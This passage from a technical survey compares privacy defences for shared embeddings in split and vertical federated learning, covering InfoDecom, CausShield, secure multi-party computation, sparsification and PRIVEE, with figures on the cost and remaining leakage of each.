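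In *InfoDecom*, Deng, Lu and Duan (2025) combine an information penalty with two other steps for images. They first divide each image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, convert each block into 64 frequencies and delete the strongest ones, which mostly describe broad areas of light and dark. They then train the encoder, using the average squared distance between the embeddings of random pairs of images as the penalty. Finally, they add noise and set its scale using their earlier leakage measure, FSInfo.

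They tested this with a trained decoder on CIFAR-10, with only the first layer of ResNet-18 on the client. When only 18 frequencies remained, the classifier did no better than chance and the decoder's error levelled off at 0.249. That is close to the variance of the pixels on the −1 to 1 scale they used, so the estimates in the last column of the table use it as the error of guessing the average.

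| Frequencies kept | Accuracy | MSE | Estimated R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 73.3% | 0.084 | 0.66 |
| 41 | 69.1% | 0.150 | 0.40 |
| 32 | 36.5% | 0.234 | 0.06 |
| 18 | 10.0% | 0.249 | 0.00 |

Deng, Lu and Duan found a better trade-off between recovery and accuracy than four earlier defences gave, but the default setting with 54 frequencies still leaves about two thirds of the variation recoverable. Deleting 13 more frequencies lowers the estimated R-squared to 0.40 and reduces accuracy by about four points, but deleting more than that makes accuracy collapse.

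The information penalty itself did very little to reduce recovery. Raising its weight from 1 to 60 reduced accuracy from 75.7 to 59.6 per cent but increased the MSE only from 0.082 to 0.089. Removing it from the default setting raised accuracy by 1.2 points and lowered the MSE by 1 per cent. One likely reason is that the encoder can reduce the distances between embeddings by making all its outputs smaller. The noise then shrinks in proportion, so the adversary can recover the features just as well.

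InfoDecom took 6.64 milliseconds per image in a test on face photographs, compared with 0.26 for the encoder alone. It needs the same kind of calculation as adaptive noise, but Deng and colleagues speed it up with smaller inputs and an approximation.

#### CausShield

A passive party doesn't hold the outcomes, so it can't measure which details the prediction needs. In *CausShield*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2026) therefore decide in advance which details are irrelevant. For each picture, the client generates a second version with the same shapes but different colours. It then trains its encoder to give both versions similar embeddings.

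Let *C*ᵢⱼ be the correlation, over a batch of pictures, between number *i* in the original's embedding and number *j* in the recoloured version's. The encoder minimises ½‖*C* − *I*‖², where *I* is the identity matrix. This pushes each number to stay the same when the colours change (*C*ᵢᵢ = 1) and not to repeat information in the other numbers (*C*ᵢⱼ = 0 for *i* ≠ *j*). Another network scores each number's usefulness, and the encoder also trains to raise the low scores.

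Jiang and colleagues compared CausShield with adaptive noise on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 71.8 per cent without a defence.

| Defence | Accuracy | MSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive noise on inputs, weak | 70.8% | 0.029 | 0.534 |
| Adaptive noise on inputs, medium | 66.7% | 0.042 | 0.416 |
| Adaptive noise on embeddings, medium | 61.7% | 0.028 | 0.612 |
| CausShield | 69.2% | 0.069 | 0.415 |

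CausShield looks much better by MSE, with an error slightly above the roughly 0.06 from guessing the average image. By SSIM, however, it only matches medium noise on the inputs, with 2.5 points more accuracy. The average image had an SSIM of only 0.145 in Hoefler and colleagues' tests. CausShield's design could explain the difference between the two measures, because an encoder that ignores colour leads to reconstructions with the wrong colours, which increases the MSE, but the shapes may survive.

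Accuracy fell more on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 62.2 to 56.9 per cent. With ResSFL, an earlier defence that uses adversarial training, accuracy was 55.6 per cent.

URVFL, the attack in the table, sends the client manipulated gradients so that the client's encoder learns to imitate one the attacker can already invert. CausShield may prevent this imitation without removing much information from the embeddings, so the test doesn't show how well a decoder trained on those embeddings would perform. Jiang and colleagues also give a proof that such embeddings resist reconstruction, but it assumes much of what they need to show, namely that embeddings hardly vary within a class.

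The method would be hard to apply to payment records. Changing a picture's colours rarely changes what it shows, but a retailer has no equally obvious way to alter a purchase history without affecting the prediction of defaults.

### Computing on embeddings that nobody sees

Encrypting embeddings in transit does not protect them from the recipient. Secure multi-party computation lets the parties calculate a prediction together without any of them seeing the embeddings.

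Secret sharing is the usual building block. Suppose an embedding contains the numbers 700 and 300. The retailer splits 700 into 412 and 288, and 300 into 950 and −650. It sends 412 and 950 to one computer and 288 and −650 to another. In a real system the shares look random, so neither pair alone reveals anything about the embedding. To compute 2 × 700 + 300, the first computer calculates 2 × 412 + 950 = 1,774 and the second calculates 2 × 288 − 650 = −74. The results add up to 1,700, the correct answer.

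Weighted sums by known weights are therefore cheap. Non-linear functions require the computers to exchange messages several times, and transformers contain many of them.

Fenaux and colleagues measured the cost in May 2026 for three clients that each hold some of a customer's card transactions and want to detect fraud. They compared three designs:

- **Everything secure.** The whole transformer runs under secure computation.
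- **Secure head.** Each client computes its embedding locally, and only the later layers, called the head, run under secure computation.
- **Hybrid.** A small part of each embedding goes through a secure head. The rest goes to an ordinary server, which can read it.

| Design | Time, local network | Time, slower network | Data per batch | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything secure, smallest model | 13,880 s for one record | Did not finish | Not reported | 86.9% |
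| Secure head, smallest model | 0.45 s for 64 records | 3.2 s | 6.4 MB | 74.2% |
| Secure head, largest model | 15 s for 64 records | 139 s | 1,732 MB | 74.2% |
| Hybrid, largest model | 0.64 s for 64 records | 3.1 s | 19 MB | 76.7% |

Each accuracy is the highest that design reached across all model sizes. Fenaux and colleagues attribute the gap between 86.9 and 74.2 per cent to dividing the model, not to cryptography, since each client's transformer processes only that client's transactions.

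The secure head is fast enough for embeddings like the retailer's. With 256 numbers per client, twice as many as in the running example, a batch took 0.54 seconds on the local network, the same as with the hybrid. The hybrid is much faster only for large heads.

At the largest size, the hybrid sends 3,072 of the 3,200 numbers in each embedding in readable form. Fenaux and colleagues protect these with adversarial training, but the attacker in that training only guesses which client sent an embedding. It guessed correctly 31.1 per cent of the time, where chance is 33.3 per cent. This result doesn't support their conclusion that the embeddings reveal nothing about the client's data. If three banks with similar customers all sent the plain transaction amount, an attacker could read every amount without being able to tell which bank sent it. They also divided the transactions among the clients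 at random, which makes the clients' data alike, and they ran no inversion attack.

Even a fully secure head reveals the prediction, so attacks on confidence scores like those of Luo and colleagues remain possible. The two computers must not collude, because together they could add up the shares. The timings cover only predictions, but a system like FedGraph-VASP uses the received embeddings during training, and those steps would have to run under secure computation too.

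### Sharing less

Simply deleting some of the numbers an encoder sends is a poor defence. In Xu and colleagues' results above, setting 90 per cent of them to zero gave about the same MSE as plain noise but reduced accuracy far more. A retrained decoder can also make good use of what remains, as Hoefler and colleagues found when the device sent only the positions of its largest outputs.

Sending embeddings less often limits averaging and exposes fewer records, but it doesn't protect the records a client sends. In the system that Lee, Khazaei and colleagues describe in *Latent Information Sharing for Accelerating Federated Learning* (October 2026), each client shares one small batch of hidden-layer outputs per round. They report about as much leakage under inversion attacks as in SplitFed, a form of split federated learning that sends such outputs to a server throughout training.

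A vertical system can also restrict what it reveals about its predictions. In *PRIVEE*, a trusted coordinator collects the embeddings, computes the confidence scores and distorts them before the active party sees them. With *K* classes, it replaces each score *c* with

*p* = *c*(1 + *uσ*) − 2/*K*,

where *σ* sets the strength and *u* is a random number. The coordinator divides the range from 0 to 1 into *K* equal intervals and draws *u* from the top interval for the highest score, from the next interval for the second-highest, and so on. This keeps the scores in order, so the predicted class never changes and accuracy stays the same. The calculation takes 1.6 milliseconds for ten classes. By comparison, differentially private noise on the scores at ε = 0.5 lowered accuracy by 64 percentage points on MNIST and by 11 on the Adult census data.

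The method greatly increased the error of Luo and colleagues' generator attack. On the drive diagnosis data, the MSE rose from 0.139 to 19.25 in one setting. An error this large suggests that the attack was unsuitable, because if the features lie between 0 and 1, always guessing 0.5 gives an MSE of at most 0.25. The distorted scores can lie far outside the range of probabilities, so a generator that tries to reproduce them through the joint model cannot succeed.

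An adversary who knows the method can undo most of the distortion before attacking. For example, with ten classes, *σ* = 4.8, a highest score of 0.9 and *u* = 0.95, the coordinator releases 0.9 × 5.56 − 0.2 = 4.80. The adversary knows that *u* lies between 0.9 and 1, so it adds 0.2 and divides the result by 5.8 and by 5.32 to find that the true score lies between 0.86 and 0.94. The paper gives the formula for this interval under the assumption that the adversary knows *σ*, but the feature-inference attacks in its experiments use the distorted scores without this correction.

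Repeated queries narrow the interval further. The adversary keeps the smallest value it has received, and its expected error after *T* queries is proportional to 1/(*T* + 1). In the example, the error is about 0.04 after one query and below 0.001 after a hundred. The paper simulates this recovery of the scores for one MNIST and one CIFAR-10 input, and the errors closely follow the formula. The paper therefore recommends limiting repeated queries and states that the method is no substitute for differential privacy. The method also offers no protection from the coordinator, which receives the embeddings themselves.

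### Protection and cost compared

The studies used different networks, datasets and attacks, so the figures in different rows of this table aren't directly comparable.

| Defence | What it protects | Against whom | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | Embeddings, less with each release | Any recipient | Accuracy from 72.5% to 65.0% |
| Local differential privacy | The whole record, up to a stated budget | Any recipient with any decoder | Noise that can swamp the embedding |
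| Adaptive noise | Moderately stretched directions | A recipient searching for matching inputs | Accuracy from 72.5% to 68.4%; about 5,000 times the computing time |
| InfoDecom | Mainly broad areas of light and dark | A server with a trained decoder | 6.64 ms per image instead of 0.26; four points of accuracy to go from an R-squared of about 0.66 to 0.40 |
| CausShield | Colour and other details the client treats as irrelevant | A server sending manipulated gradients | Accuracy from 71.8% to 69.2% |
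| Encryption in transit | Embeddings on the network | Eavesdroppers only | 0.1 ms per embedding in FedGraph-VASP |
| Secure head | The complete embedding, but not the prediction | All participants, unless the computing parties collude | 0.45 to 15 s and 6 MB to 1.7 GB per 64 records on a local network |
| Deleting 90% of the numbers | Part of each embedding | A recipient searching for matching inputs | Accuracy from 72.5% to 51.8% or less |
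| *PRIVEE* | Exact confidence scores | An active party that doesn't adapt its attack | No accuracy; 1.6 ms per prediction; a trusted coordinator |
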